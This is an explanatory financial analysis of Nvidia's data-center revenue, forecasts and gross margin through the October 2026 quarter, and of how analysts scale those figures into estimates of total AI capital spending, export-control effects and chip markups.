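# Nvidia's data-center revenue and gross margin as a gauge of AI spending

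## What Nvidia reports and how its data-center sales have grown

Nvidia is an American company that designs computer chips and the systems around them. It began with graphics for computer games, but its main product is now the AI accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Most of the buyers are large cloud and internet companies, which record the purchases as capital spending (capex), or money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings, power equipment and servers. They rarely separate AI spending from other capex in their accounts. Nvidia reports its sales every three months, and because it sells most of the chips that run AI systems, analysts use its data-center revenue to gauge global spending on AI hardware.

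Data-center revenue covers chips, complete systems, networking equipment and related software and services for data centers. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, it made up $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in total revenue. The other $8.2 billion came from what the company now calls Edge Computing, which covers gaming, PCs, workstations, cars and robots.

### The calendar and the categories

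Nvidia (2026) states in its report for the July quarter that its fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January. Each fiscal year is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on January 26, 2026 and runs to January 31, 2027, about a month behind calendar 2026. Databases do not always match Nvidia's fiscal quarters to the right calendar quarters. OpenCapital, a site that republishes the filing, labels the quarter that ended on July 26 as the third calendar quarter of 2026, although 65 of its 91 days fell in April, May and June.

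Nvidia reports most of its results both under GAAP, the generally accepted accounting principles of the United States, and under its own "non-GAAP" definitions, which leave out items such as acquisition costs and gains on shares in other companies. Revenue is the same in both versions, but profit can differ a great deal. For the April 2026 quarter, Nvidia (2026) reports net income of $58.3 billion under GAAP and $45.5 billion under its non-GAAP definitions. The GAAP figure is higher mainly because it includes $15.9 billion of gains on shares.

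Nvidia also changed its non-GAAP definition in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, when it stopped excluding the cost of paying employees in stock. It recalculated older quarters to match, so non-GAAP operating expenses for the July 2025 quarter were $3.8 billion in its November 2025 release but $5.4 billion in its August 2026 release. Gross margin for the quarter barely changed, from 72.7% to 72.5%. None of this affects revenue, which is one reason to prefer revenue as the gauge.

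Nvidia has changed how it breaks down data-center revenue. It used to divide it by product. For the October 2025 quarter, Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* gives $43.0 billion for compute (processors and systems) and $8.2 billion for networking (the equipment that connects them). By mid-2026 the company divided it by customer instead, into Hyperscale (the largest cloud and internet companies) and "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise", or ACIE. In the October 2026 quarter, Hyperscale revenue was $60.1 billion and ACIE revenue was $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the earnings filing. One breakdown can't be converted into the other because both customer groups buy both kinds of product.

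The customer split is useful, but even Nvidia finds it hard to predict. In August 2026, a month into the quarter, chief financial officer Colette Kress told analysts that ACIE would drive most of the quarter's growth and that Hyperscale would pick up later, according to FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Instead, Hyperscale grew by about $11 billion that quarter and ACIE by about $7.5 billion.

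Nvidia's filings also report a segment called Compute & Networking, which is easy to mistake for data-center revenue. The segment is broader and, as defined in the report for the April 2026 quarter, includes the company's automotive business. That business brought in $592 million in the October 2025 quarter, so using the segment's revenue as data-center revenue causes a small error every quarter.

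### The revenue series

The annual totals below come from Nvidia's annual reports, and the quarterly totals come from its earnings releases, including those of February and May 2026.

| Period | Ended | Data-center revenue ($ billion) | Change on previous quarter | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | January 2023 | 15.0 | | |
| Fiscal 2024 | January 2024 | 47.5 | | +217% |
| Fiscal 2025 | January 2025 | 115.2 | | +142% |
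| Fiscal 2026 | January 2026 | 193.7 | | +68% |
| Q1 fiscal 2026 | April 2025 | 39.1 | +10% | +73% |
| Q2 fiscal 2026 | July 2025 | 41.1 | +5% | +56% |
| Q3 fiscal 2026 | October 2025 | 51.2 | +25% | +66% |
| Q4 fiscal 2026 | January 2026 | 62.3 | +22% | +75% |
| Q1 fiscal 2027 | April 2026 | 75.2 | +21% | +92% |
| Q2 fiscal 2027 | July 2026 | 89.0 | +18% | +117% |
| Q3 fiscal 2027 | October 2026 | 107.6 | +21% | +110% |

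The rounded figures for the four quarters of fiscal 2025 add up to $115.3 billion, which is $0.1 billion more than the annual total, but small discrepancies like this are normal. A quarter's growth rate can also be used to check the figure for the same quarter a year earlier. For example, revenue of $75.2 billion was 92% more than a year earlier, and dividing 75.2 by 1.92 gives $39.2 billion, which matches the reported $39.1 billion within rounding.

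Nvidia now makes more data-center revenue in two weeks than it did in all of fiscal 2023. Data-center revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 was $271.8 billion, 40% more than in all of fiscal 2026. Quarterly revenue has grown 18% to 25% over the previous quarter since October 2025. Because the base keeps growing, the dollar increases have grown too, from $10 billion in the October 2025 quarter to almost $19 billion in the latest one.

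The last row is less well documented than the others. Nvidia usually files its 10-Q, the detailed quarterly report that US regulators require, on the day it announces its results. In November 2026 it postponed the filing to "the coming weeks", as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*. It then missed the December 4 deadline. The company had found "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, meaning flaws that could let a significant error in the accounts go unnoticed. It plans to file within a five-day extension, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*. As of December 6, it had still not filed the report.

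The control weaknesses Nvidia described probably matter little, so far, to someone who only wants the revenue figure. They concern senior managers who did not report personal relationships and staff who did not pass internal reports about them upwards, not the counting of sales. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026) reports that Nvidia knows of no misstatement in its earlier accounts and has announced no restatement. However, the company is re-examining some shipments of export-controlled products in Taiwan and the accounting for them, according to Bomey's *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"* (2026). An error of $1 billion would change the October figure by less than 1%. The figure is good enough to use, but the 10-Q is worth checking when it comes out.

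### A quarter with an extra week

In November 2026 Nvidia forecast total revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027. The midpoint would be about 12% higher than the third quarter's $115.8 billion.

It is not. Fifty-two weeks fall a day or two short of a calendar year, so a company whose year always ends on a Sunday has to add a week every few years. Fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks, and Nvidia puts the extra one in the fourth quarter. The forecast covers 14 weeks, and the third quarter had 13. On an even weekly pace:

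- $130 billion ÷ 14 = $9.29 billion a week
- $9.29 billion × 13 = $120.7 billion
- $120.7 billion ÷ $115.8 billion = 1.04, or growth of 4%

The result is 1% at the low end of Nvidia's range and 7% at the high end. Forecast growth from the previous year is also lower over 13 weeks, at 77%. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, put the growth at about 90%, which is correct for the quarter as Nvidia will report it.

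The estimate of comparable growth assumes that sales are spread evenly over the quarter's 14 weeks. Nvidia has only just begun to ship a new system, Vera Rubin, and if deliveries rise through the quarter, the last week will account for more than a fourteenth of sales. Comparable growth would then be below 4%.

Nvidia's forecasts tend to be low, so growth may slow less than the latest one suggests. Nvidia forecast $108 billion for the third quarter and sold 7% more; for the last quarter of fiscal 2026, it forecast $65 billion and sold 5% more. Beating the latest forecast by a similar margin would lift growth to about 10%. But forecast growth has also slowed. Nvidia forecast quarter-over-quarter growth of 14% in November 2025 and 12% in August 2026. The latest forecast is for 4% after adjusting for the extra week; without that adjustment, forecast growth appears unchanged from August.

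### Deliveries and orders

Nvidia records revenue when it delivers products, not when customers order them. Many deliveries go to server makers and system integrators, who still have to assemble the machines, so Nvidia reports the revenue before the chips are in use in a data center. The cash may arrive even later. In the July 2026 quarter, unpaid customer bills grew by $22.3 billion, which Kress attributed to longer payment terms for certain large buyers.

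Deliveries follow orders closely when supply keeps up with demand, but supply is currently short. In August 2026 Kress forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028 and called this a "supply-constrained outlook". She said customers' forecasts pointed to "our growth doubling next year", by which she seems to have meant that revenue would double. She expected the shortage to last at least until the end of fiscal 2028.

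With those numbers, if fiscal 2027 revenue is 100, customers want 200 the following year and Nvidia can deliver 170. Customers could cut their plans by 15%, to 170, without reducing Nvidia's revenue. In a shortage, revenue therefore measures what Nvidia and its suppliers can produce, and it is slow to show a fall in demand. It also understates demand as long as customers' forecasts are sincere. There is some reason to doubt that they are, because the 200 is Nvidia's account of what buyers intend, and buyers who expect to receive less than they ask for have a reason to ask for more.

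In November Nvidia raised the forecast from 70% to 75%. If supply is the limit, the increase mostly reflects a change in supply. Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers also suggest this, since they rose from $279 billion to $390 billion during the quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia noted in its report for the April quarter, however, that it can cancel or reschedule some of these commitments before it places final orders. Some of the growth in revenue will also come from higher prices rather than more computing power. Kress said in August that price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, after a steep rise in the cost of memory chips.

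If fourth-quarter revenue is $130 billion, fiscal 2027 would end at about $424 billion, and growth of 75% would bring fiscal 2028 to about $741 billion. That growth rate is lowered by the extra week in fiscal 2027, since fiscal 2028 has only 52 weeks. Compared with 52 weeks of fiscal 2027, the same forecast is growth of about 79%.

### China as a test of the series

The US government has changed what Nvidia may sell to China several times, so China is a good test of whether the revenue series can gauge policy. China accounted for about a fifth of data-center revenue before October 2023, when Washington banned the chips Nvidia was then selling there. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip weak enough to meet the new limits. In April 2025 the government required a license for the H20 as well, and sales stopped. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for inventory it could no longer sell.

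That restriction slowed the growth of data-center revenue, which rose by only 5% between the April and July quarters of 2025, the lowest rate in the table. Nvidia said at the time that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the April quarter before the rule took effect, and that H20 sales fell by about $4 billion in the next quarter. Without that drop, growth would have been 15%. The charge does not appear in the series because Nvidia booked it as a cost. The slowdown lasted one quarter, and in the October 2025 quarter revenue grew by 25%, with H20 sales that Kress called "insignificant".

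In 2026 the U.S. government licensed some sales of the H200, a more powerful chip of the same generation as the H20. These sales made up less than 1% of data-center revenue in the July quarter, and Nvidia's forecasts in August and November assumed no data-center compute revenue from China.

China's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue fell from a fifth in fiscal 2023 to less than 1% in the July 2026 quarter, but its dollar sales there may have been about the same in both periods. A fifth of fiscal 2023's revenue is $3 billion, or $750 million a quarter, and 1% of the July 2026 quarter's is $890 million. Growth elsewhere could therefore account for all of the change in share. Sales to China were several times higher in early 2025, when export controls were already in force. China's share of revenue is a poor measure of the controls' effect, at least while total revenue is growing this fast.

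The series also can't be used to measure how much revenue the export controls cost Nvidia. A fifth of the October 2026 quarter's revenue, or $21.5 billion, would overstate the short-run loss. Nvidia sells everything it can make, so any chip for a Chinese buyer would have had to come out of another customer's delivery, and the short-run loss could be close to zero. The loss would be larger over several years, because with more buyers Nvidia could have ordered more production in advance.

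The figure is an even weaker measure of how much computing power Chinese companies have, which is the question that matters most to the policy. It counts sales to customers based in China. It leaves out Chinese-made chips, and it leaves out Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad, because the customer in those sales is the data center's owner. Nvidia's figures by country do not fill the gap, because a customer's billing address can differ from the place of delivery. EconoTimes reports that customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of total revenue in fiscal 2025, while less than 2% of revenue came from products that Nvidia shipped there. The extent of smuggling is also unknown. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and longtime chief executive, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that computers with the company's chips were reaching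 China, according to the same outlet, and the investigation by Nvidia's board now extends to possible breaches of export rules.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Nvidia's forecasts assume no compute revenue from China, but this does not protect them from the rule. A cloud company in Southeast Asia that rents its GPUs to a Chinese AI lab is an ordinary ACIE customer, and if it cannot get a license, the lost sale will reduce revenue that was not counted as Chinese.

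## Estimating total AI capital spending from Nvidia's sales

Nvidia's data-center revenue covers only part of what AI data centers cost. Some buyers use other companies' chips, and all of them also pay for land, buildings, power supply and cooling. To estimate total AI capital spending, analysts therefore scale the revenue up twice:

Total AI capital spending = data-center revenue ÷ Nvidia's share of spending on AI chips and networking ÷ that equipment's share of the full cost of a data center

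Suppose Nvidia sells $75 billion of AI chips and networking equipment and has 75% of that market. The whole market is then $100 billion. If chips and networking make up 60% of the cost of a data center, total spending is about $167 billion. Nvidia publishes its revenue, but both percentages are estimates, and most of the error comes from them.

### Nvidia's share of spending on AI chips

*AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, has the most detailed public data on the chip market. It estimates how many chips the main designers have sold and adds up different chips by how many operations per second each can perform. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months*, a January 2026 summary of these figures, reports that Nvidia's chips made up over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google and Amazon accounted for most of the rest.

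Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom. Amazon's equivalent is Trainium. Both companies have used these chips mainly in their own data centers. AMD, like Nvidia, sells GPUs to other companies, and Epoch AI attributes most of its 2024 sales to Meta and Microsoft. Huawei's Ascend chips go to Chinese customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. That figure includes their Nvidia and AMD chips, so Huawei's share was smaller. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in those for Trainium.

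The 60% figure is out of date because Epoch AI's ownership data end with 2025, and capacity was doubling every seven months. If that pace continued, about 70% of the capacity that exists in December 2026 was added that year, so the estimate doesn't cover it.

A share of capacity is also different from a share of dollars, which is what the formula needs. Nvidia's customers pay a price that includes Nvidia's profit, while Google pays Broadcom for TPUs and earns any further profit itself. Epoch AI values each chip at what its buyer pays, so a TPU costs less in these data than an Nvidia chip of the same capacity. If Nvidia has 60% of capacity, its share of spending depends on how much rival equipment costs per unit of capacity:

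- the same as Nvidia's: 60 ÷ (60 + 40) = 60%
- half as much: 60 ÷ (60 + 20) = 75%
- a quarter as much: 60 ÷ (60 + 10) = 86%

Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to its TPUs. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Google spent only about $12 billion to $13 billion on TPU chips that year, less than 7% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in fiscal 2026. This comparison somewhat overstates Nvidia's share, because Nvidia's revenue includes networking and complete systems, while the TPU figure covers only chips. A range of 60% to 80% for Nvidia's share of spending seems reasonable. The top of the range would mean that rival equipment costs a little over a third as much as Nvidia's per unit of computing capacity.

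It is hard to tell whether Nvidia's share has risen or fallen in 2026. Google has begun to sell TPU systems to other companies, and OpenAI is designing its own chip. But Nvidia's sales have grown fastest among customers that don't design chips, and Amazon, which designs its own, is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and mid-2028, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

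Nvidia's share of spending on AI equipment matters most when a large customer switches to its own chips. Suppose Google replaced $10 billion of quarterly Nvidia purchases with TPUs that provide the same capacity for $5 billion. Nvidia's data-center revenue would fall by about 9% from its October 2026 level. Anyone who still assumed Nvidia's share was 75% would conclude that spending on AI equipment had fallen by $13 billion, when it had fallen by $5 billion. If Google spent the $5 billion it saved on more TPUs, total spending would not have fallen.

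If Google replaces Nvidia chips with its own during a shortage, Nvidia's revenue is unlikely to show it, because other customers would buy the chips Google gave up. Companies may also use in-house chips in addition to Nvidia's rather than in place of them. Epoch AI cites an industry analyst who said that a shortage of TPUs had forced Google to buy large quantities of Nvidia GPUs. Switching to in-house chips will distort spending estimates based on Nvidia's revenue more once supply catches up with demand, which is also when people will look to that revenue for signs of a slowdown.

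### The equipment's share of a data center's cost

AI companies measure data centers by the power they draw, in gigawatts. Kress said in August 2026 that Nvidia's "revenue opportunity" per gigawatt had risen from about $18 billion with its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Part of the increase comes from selling more kinds of equipment for each site, including central processors and several types of networking. These figures are potential sales, so a customer that builds a gigawatt of Vera Rubin capacity but buys its networking elsewhere spends less than $40 billion with Nvidia.

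On the same call, Huang put the full cost of a gigawatt at about $60 billion, up from about $30 billion "about five years ago". He gave no full-cost figure for Blackwell. Costs other than Nvidia's part come to $12 billion per gigawatt for Hopper and $20 billion for Vera Rubin, so the Blackwell row below adds $12 billion to $20 billion to Nvidia's $25 billion.

| Generation | Nvidia revenue per gigawatt ($ billion) | Full cost per gigawatt ($ billion) | Nvidia's part of the cost | Full cost ÷ Nvidia revenue |
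|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 18 | 30 | 60% | 1.7 |
| Blackwell | 25 | 37–45 | 56–68% | 1.5–1.8 |
| Vera Rubin | 40 | 60 | 67% | 1.5 |

These are round numbers from the seller, and they are not fully consistent. Later in the call, Huang spoke of "$50 billion data centers". If he meant a gigawatt of Vera Rubin capacity, Nvidia's share would be 80% and the multiplier only 1.25.

Figures from Alphabet, Google's parent company, provide a check from the buyer's side. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Alphabet said that servers and networking made up about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and data centers the other 35%. The 65% includes ordinary servers as well as AI equipment, and many of Google's accelerators are TPUs, so the close match with Nvidia's figures may be partly coincidence. Still, Alphabet's split suggests that 80%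 is too high for the industry as a whole.

A multiplier based on one generation of chips goes out of date with the next. Doubling Nvidia's revenue to estimate the full cost would overshoot by about 20% for Hopper and by a third for Vera Rubin. The error is much larger for estimates of physical capacity. Sales of $107.6 billion would equip 6.0 gigawatts at Hopper's $18 billion per gigawatt but only 2.7 gigawatts at Vera Rubin's $40 billion, so Nvidia's revenue can double while the number of gigawatts it equips falls.

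### A worked estimate for fiscal 2027

Nvidia's data-center revenue for the first three quarters was $271.8 billion. Data centers accounted for 93% of the company's revenue in the third quarter. If that share holds in the fourth quarter, for which Nvidia forecasts $130 billion in total revenue, data-center revenue for the year will be about $393 billion.

Most of this revenue comes from Blackwell. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the October quarter, its first on sale, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The Blackwell row is therefore the best guide to the second share, and 55% to 70% covers it with a little room on either side. Combining the shares that give the smallest and largest totals:

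- Low: $393 billion ÷ 0.80 = $491 billion, and $491 billion ÷ 0.70 = $702 billion
- High: $393 billion ÷ 0.60 = $655 billion, and $655 billion ÷ 0.55 = $1,191 billion

The high result is 70% above the low one. Better data on Nvidia's market share would narrow the range slightly more than better data on construction costs.

The formula itself is also biased, because it assumes equipment makes up the same share of costs at every data center. That share is lower at sites with cheaper chips, since the building and power supply cost just as much. If companies build three gigawatts with Nvidia equipment at $40 billion per gigawatt and two with rival equipment at $20 billion per gigawatt, and other costs are $20 billion per gigawatt, the true total is $260 billion. Nvidia's equipment accounts for 75% of equipment spending and 67% of the cost of the sites that use it, so the formula gives $120 billion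 ÷ 0.75 ÷ 0.67, or about $240 billion, which is 8% too low.

### Checking the estimate against buyers' spending

Most AI capital spending comes from the hyperscalers, which publish their total capex every quarter. In August Kress said the top five would spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. The companies' own figures, which Fitzgerald collected at the end of October, cover all five except Oracle.

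| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 ($ billion) | 2026 forecast in January ($ billion) | 2026 forecast in October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | about 45 | 140+ | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | over 210 | 640+ | 720–740 |

Microsoft's quarterly figure is the total minus the other three companies' spending, and its January forecast is Fitzgerald's estimate. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. With Oracle included, Kress's figure of nearly $800 billion for 2026 looks about right.

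Kress's $1.3 trillion estimate for 2027 has less support because the companies have so far described their plans without giving figures, as in Amazon's "meaningfully more" and Alphabet's "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies other than Oracle will likely spend $1 trillion. Oracle would have to spend about $300 billion to make up the difference, so either Kress's figure is too high or Fitzgerald's is too low.

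The buyers' figures are for calendar 2026, so the estimate from Nvidia's sales should cover the same period. Removing January 2027 and adding most of January 2026 lowers data-center revenue from $393 billion to about $370 billion. The formula then gives total AI capital spending of $660 billion to $1.12 trillion.

Some hyperscaler capital spending is not for AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business, AWS, and much of the rest to other needs such as warehouses. Over a full year at that ratio, Amazon's spending outside AWS would be about $77 billion, a tenth of the top five's total. The companies also spend an undisclosed amount on ordinary cloud servers. If a quarter of the $800 billion is not for AI, their AI spending is $600 billion.

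ACIE customers, the other buyers, account for about 44% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, or $163 billion of the $370 billion. Few of them use in-house chips, so only the second step of the formula applies, which puts their AI capital spending at $230 billion to $300 billion. Adding this to hyperscaler capex would put total AI capital spending between $830 billion, if a quarter of that capex is excluded, and $1.1 trillion, if all of it is included.

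This falls in the upper part of the range from Nvidia's sales. The low result is hard to defend because if total AI spending were $660 billion and other buyers accounted for $230 billion, only $430 billion would be left for the hyperscalers, little more than half of their capex. Timing probably explains part of the difference. Huang said customers often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. When the industry is growing this fast, much of this year's construction is for chips that Nvidia will deliver later, but the formula counts construction only in proportion to this year's chips.

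The buyers' total may also be too high because it includes some chips twice. Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI chips, are ACIE customers. Kress said that part of ACIE's growth in the July quarter came from hyperscalers buying capacity to supplement their own data centers. If CoreWeave buys $10 billion of Nvidia systems and rents them to Microsoft, adding Microsoft's rent to CoreWeave's purchase would count the same systems twice.

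Leaving out rent does not eliminate double counting, because companies record some long leases as capex. Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon includes finance leases, which accounting rules treat much like purchases. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries", which suggests that its capex also includes capacity that other companies build. The size of the overlap is unknown. AI developers' spending on computing does not belong in the total either, because it is a cost of using the chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon.

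### How concentrated Nvidia's customers are

Hyperscale customers accounted for 56% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the October 2026 quarter, and ACIE customers for the rest. Nvidia's revenue from ACIE customers had grown by 195% in a year, according to secwatch.observer, which puts it at about $16 billion in the October 2025 quarter. Hyperscale's share was 69% in that earlier quarter, so Nvidia appears to have become less dependent on its largest customers, although the change is smaller than it looks because some ACIE customers are neoclouds that rent to hyperscalers.

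"Hyperscale" may also include more than the five companies in the capex figures. Nvidia said that its top five customers made up slightly over 50% of data-center revenue in the January 2026 quarter, while the Hyperscale share works out at 69% for the previous quarter. The share could have fallen that much in one quarter, but a difference in definitions seems more likely.

Nvidia does not disclose each customer's share of its revenue. Epoch AI used Nvidia's statements, analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending to estimate who ended up with its products in 2025. It attributed 21% of data-center revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle. By these estimates, if Microsoft cut its purchases by a fifth and nobody else took the chips, Nvidia's data-center revenue would fall by about 4%.

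Nvidia's regulatory filings instead measure concentration by direct customer, meaning the company that Nvidia bills. Four direct customers each made up 11% to 13% of revenue over three quarters, or 44% to 52% together. Although that is close to the hyperscalers' share, the four may not be Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google. Hyperscalers often buy through server makers, and companies such as Supermicro resell Nvidia's chips inside their own machines. Epoch AI warns that the anonymous figures may not show who finally owns the chips. A server maker that accounts for 12% of Nvidia's revenue could be supplying several hyperscalers, and one hyperscaler's orders could be spread across all four direct customers.

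## Turning the margin into a markup and the revenue into a stock of chips

Gross margin is revenue minus the cost of the goods sold, as a share of revenue. For Nvidia, that cost is mostly what it pays other companies to make its chips, memory and systems, because it owns no chip factories. The markup compares the same profit with the cost instead: it is price minus cost, as a share of cost. If the gross margin is m:

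- Price = cost ÷ (1 − m)
- Markup = m ÷ (1 − m)

At a 75% margin, a product that costs $25 to make sells for $100, a 300% markup. Small changes in the margin make large changes in the markup. At 80%, the same product sells for $125, a 400% markup.

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* applies this to a single Blackwell-generation chip, the B200. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, costs $2,900. The packaging that joins the parts costs $1,100, and the silicon that does the calculations makes up less than 15% of the total. A cost of $6,400 implies a price of $25,600 at a 75% margin and $32,000 at 80%.

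But the cost estimate runs from $5,700 to $7,300, so the implied price could be from $22,800 to $36,500. Epoch AI considers this method less credible than reported prices, since outsiders do not know Nvidia's margin on the B200. Huang said in March 2024 that the chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. At a cost of $6,400, those prices would give a margin of 79% to 84%.

### Nvidia's margin since fiscal 2023

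The annual figures below come from Nvidia's annual reports, and the quarterly ones come from its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results* and other earnings releases. All are GAAP.

| Period | Gross margin | Markup |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 56.9% | 132% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 72.7% | 266% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 75.0% | 300% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 71.1% | 246% |
| Q1 fiscal 2026 | 60.5% | 153% |
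| Q2 fiscal 2026 | 72.4% | 262% |
| Q3 fiscal 2026 | 73.4% | 276% |
| Q2 fiscal 2027 | 75.0% | 300% |
| Q3 fiscal 2027 | 74.8% | 297% |
| Q4 fiscal 2027 (forecast) | 71–72% | 245–257% |
| Fiscal 2028 (forecast) | 72–73% | 257–270% |

The rise in gross margin between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024 overstates how much more Nvidia charged for AI chips. Data centers brought in only 56% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2023, and the company also wrote down inventory that year after demand for gaming chips fell. The margin was low in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 mostly because of the $4.5 billion H20 charge, which reduced it by about ten percentage points.

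In November 2025 Kress said that input costs were rising but that Nvidia was working to keep the margin "in the mid-seventies", according to a call summary reposted by Climateer Invest (2025). Nvidia kept it there through October 2026. The margin for the October quarter was above the 74% Nvidia had forecast in August, so its margin forecasts, like its revenue forecasts, can be too low. Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the November 2026 call, attributes the better result to the mix of products.

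### What the "Nvidia tax" leaves out

The "Nvidia tax" is an informal name for the part of a buyer's hardware bill that exceeds what Nvidia's products cost to make. At a 74.8% margin, it came to about $80 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue for the October 2026 quarter.

That calculation applies the whole company's margin to its data-center business, but the error is small now. If Nvidia's margin on its other $8.2 billion of revenue were only 50%, the data-center margin would be 76.7%. Differences between data-center products matter more. Epoch AI's estimate of about 80% for the B200 suggests that Nvidia has lower margins on some of its other equipment. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) points out that Nvidia's complete systems combine processors, memory and networking, which have different cost structures.

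The cost of goods also excludes research, which Nvidia counts as an operating expense. Research spending explains little of Nvidia's current margin, though it is a common defense of high chip margins. All operating expenses, including sales and administration, were $9.2 billion in the October 2026 quarter, or 8% of revenue. Adding them to the cost of goods still leaves a markup of about 200%. In fiscal 2023, operating expenses were 41% of revenue, and today's sales arguably repay some of that earlier work. But those expenses totaled about $11 billion for the whole year, and Nvidia's operating profit in the October 2026 quarter alone was seven times as much.

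The tax is also more than a buyer could save by switching to in-house chips, because the companies that help make those chips charge a margin too. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom earns a margin of about 60% on Google's TPUs, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%. If Broadcom supplied the $25 product from the first example at a 60% margin, it would charge $62.50. The buyer would save $37.50 on Nvidia's $100 price, half of the $75 "tax", and would have to pay for its own design work out of those savings.

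Google is trying to reduce Broadcom's role. It has a parallel project for its eighth-generation TPU with MediaTek, which takes lower margins and does not mark up the memory it passes on, according to TBPN Digest (2025). Amazon designs more of its chip itself. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, according to Epoch AI. An H100 sells for more than $20,000, and its rated speed is about 1.5 times that of a Trainium2.

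Chip prices alone exaggerate the savings, because a working system needs much more than accelerators. SemiAnalysis's *AI Server Cost Analysis* (Patel and Wong, May 2023) put the GPUs in an eight-H100 server at $195,000 and the whole server at about $270,000, according to Epoch AI. By 2025 SemiAnalysis put the whole server at $190,000 for hyperscalers. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs, costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. HSBC estimates $2.6 million for the rack.

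SemiAnalysis's *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) compared Google's seventh-generation TPU with Nvidia's GB200 systems. According to The Decoder, it found that Google's total cost of ownership, which includes purchase, power and operation, was about 44% lower per chip. The gap in chip prices is much wider. Epoch AI's median price for the TPU is $12,000, about a third of its estimate for the GPU in a GB200, although the two have similar peak speeds. Outside customers save less than Google because they pay Google a markup. In later tests against the B200 and B300, SemiAnalysis measured up to 50% more performance per dollar for the TPU, so the same work cost up to a third less.

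Competition can also lower what buyers pay Nvidia. The Decoder reported that the mere existence of TPUs had saved OpenAI 30% on Nvidia chips. But according to Eastmoney's account of the November 2026 call, Nvidia charges all customers the same prices. Both reports could be true if OpenAI received its savings as something other than a lower price, such as an investment. In that case, the gross margin would overstate what Nvidia earns from the sales.

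### The memory squeeze of 2026

Nvidia's costs include its suppliers' profits, and in 2026 the memory makers' profits rose sharply. According to Insider Monkey's *Micron's Gross Margin Just Beat Nvidia's. Nvidia's Memory Problem Explains Why*, Micron, one of the three main memory suppliers, had a gross margin of 84.9% in its fiscal third quarter, which is equivalent to a markup of more than 560%.

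The cost of the memory in a Vera Rubin system is uncertain. Morgan Stanley puts it at $2 million of a $7.8 million rack, up 435%, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* reports an estimate of $24,297 for each "Superchip", a unit of two GPUs and a central processor, which is 62% of the unit's cost. At 36 Superchips per rack, the memory would cost less than $900,000. The estimates may use prices from different dates, or only one may include a markup.

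In August 2026 Kress told analysts that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and were "headed even higher into next year", according to NVIDIA. She forecast that the gross margin would bottom out at 71% to 72% in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027, then settle at 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028 after Nvidia raised its prices. Nvidia kept the fourth-quarter forecast in its November release, which TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reproduces.

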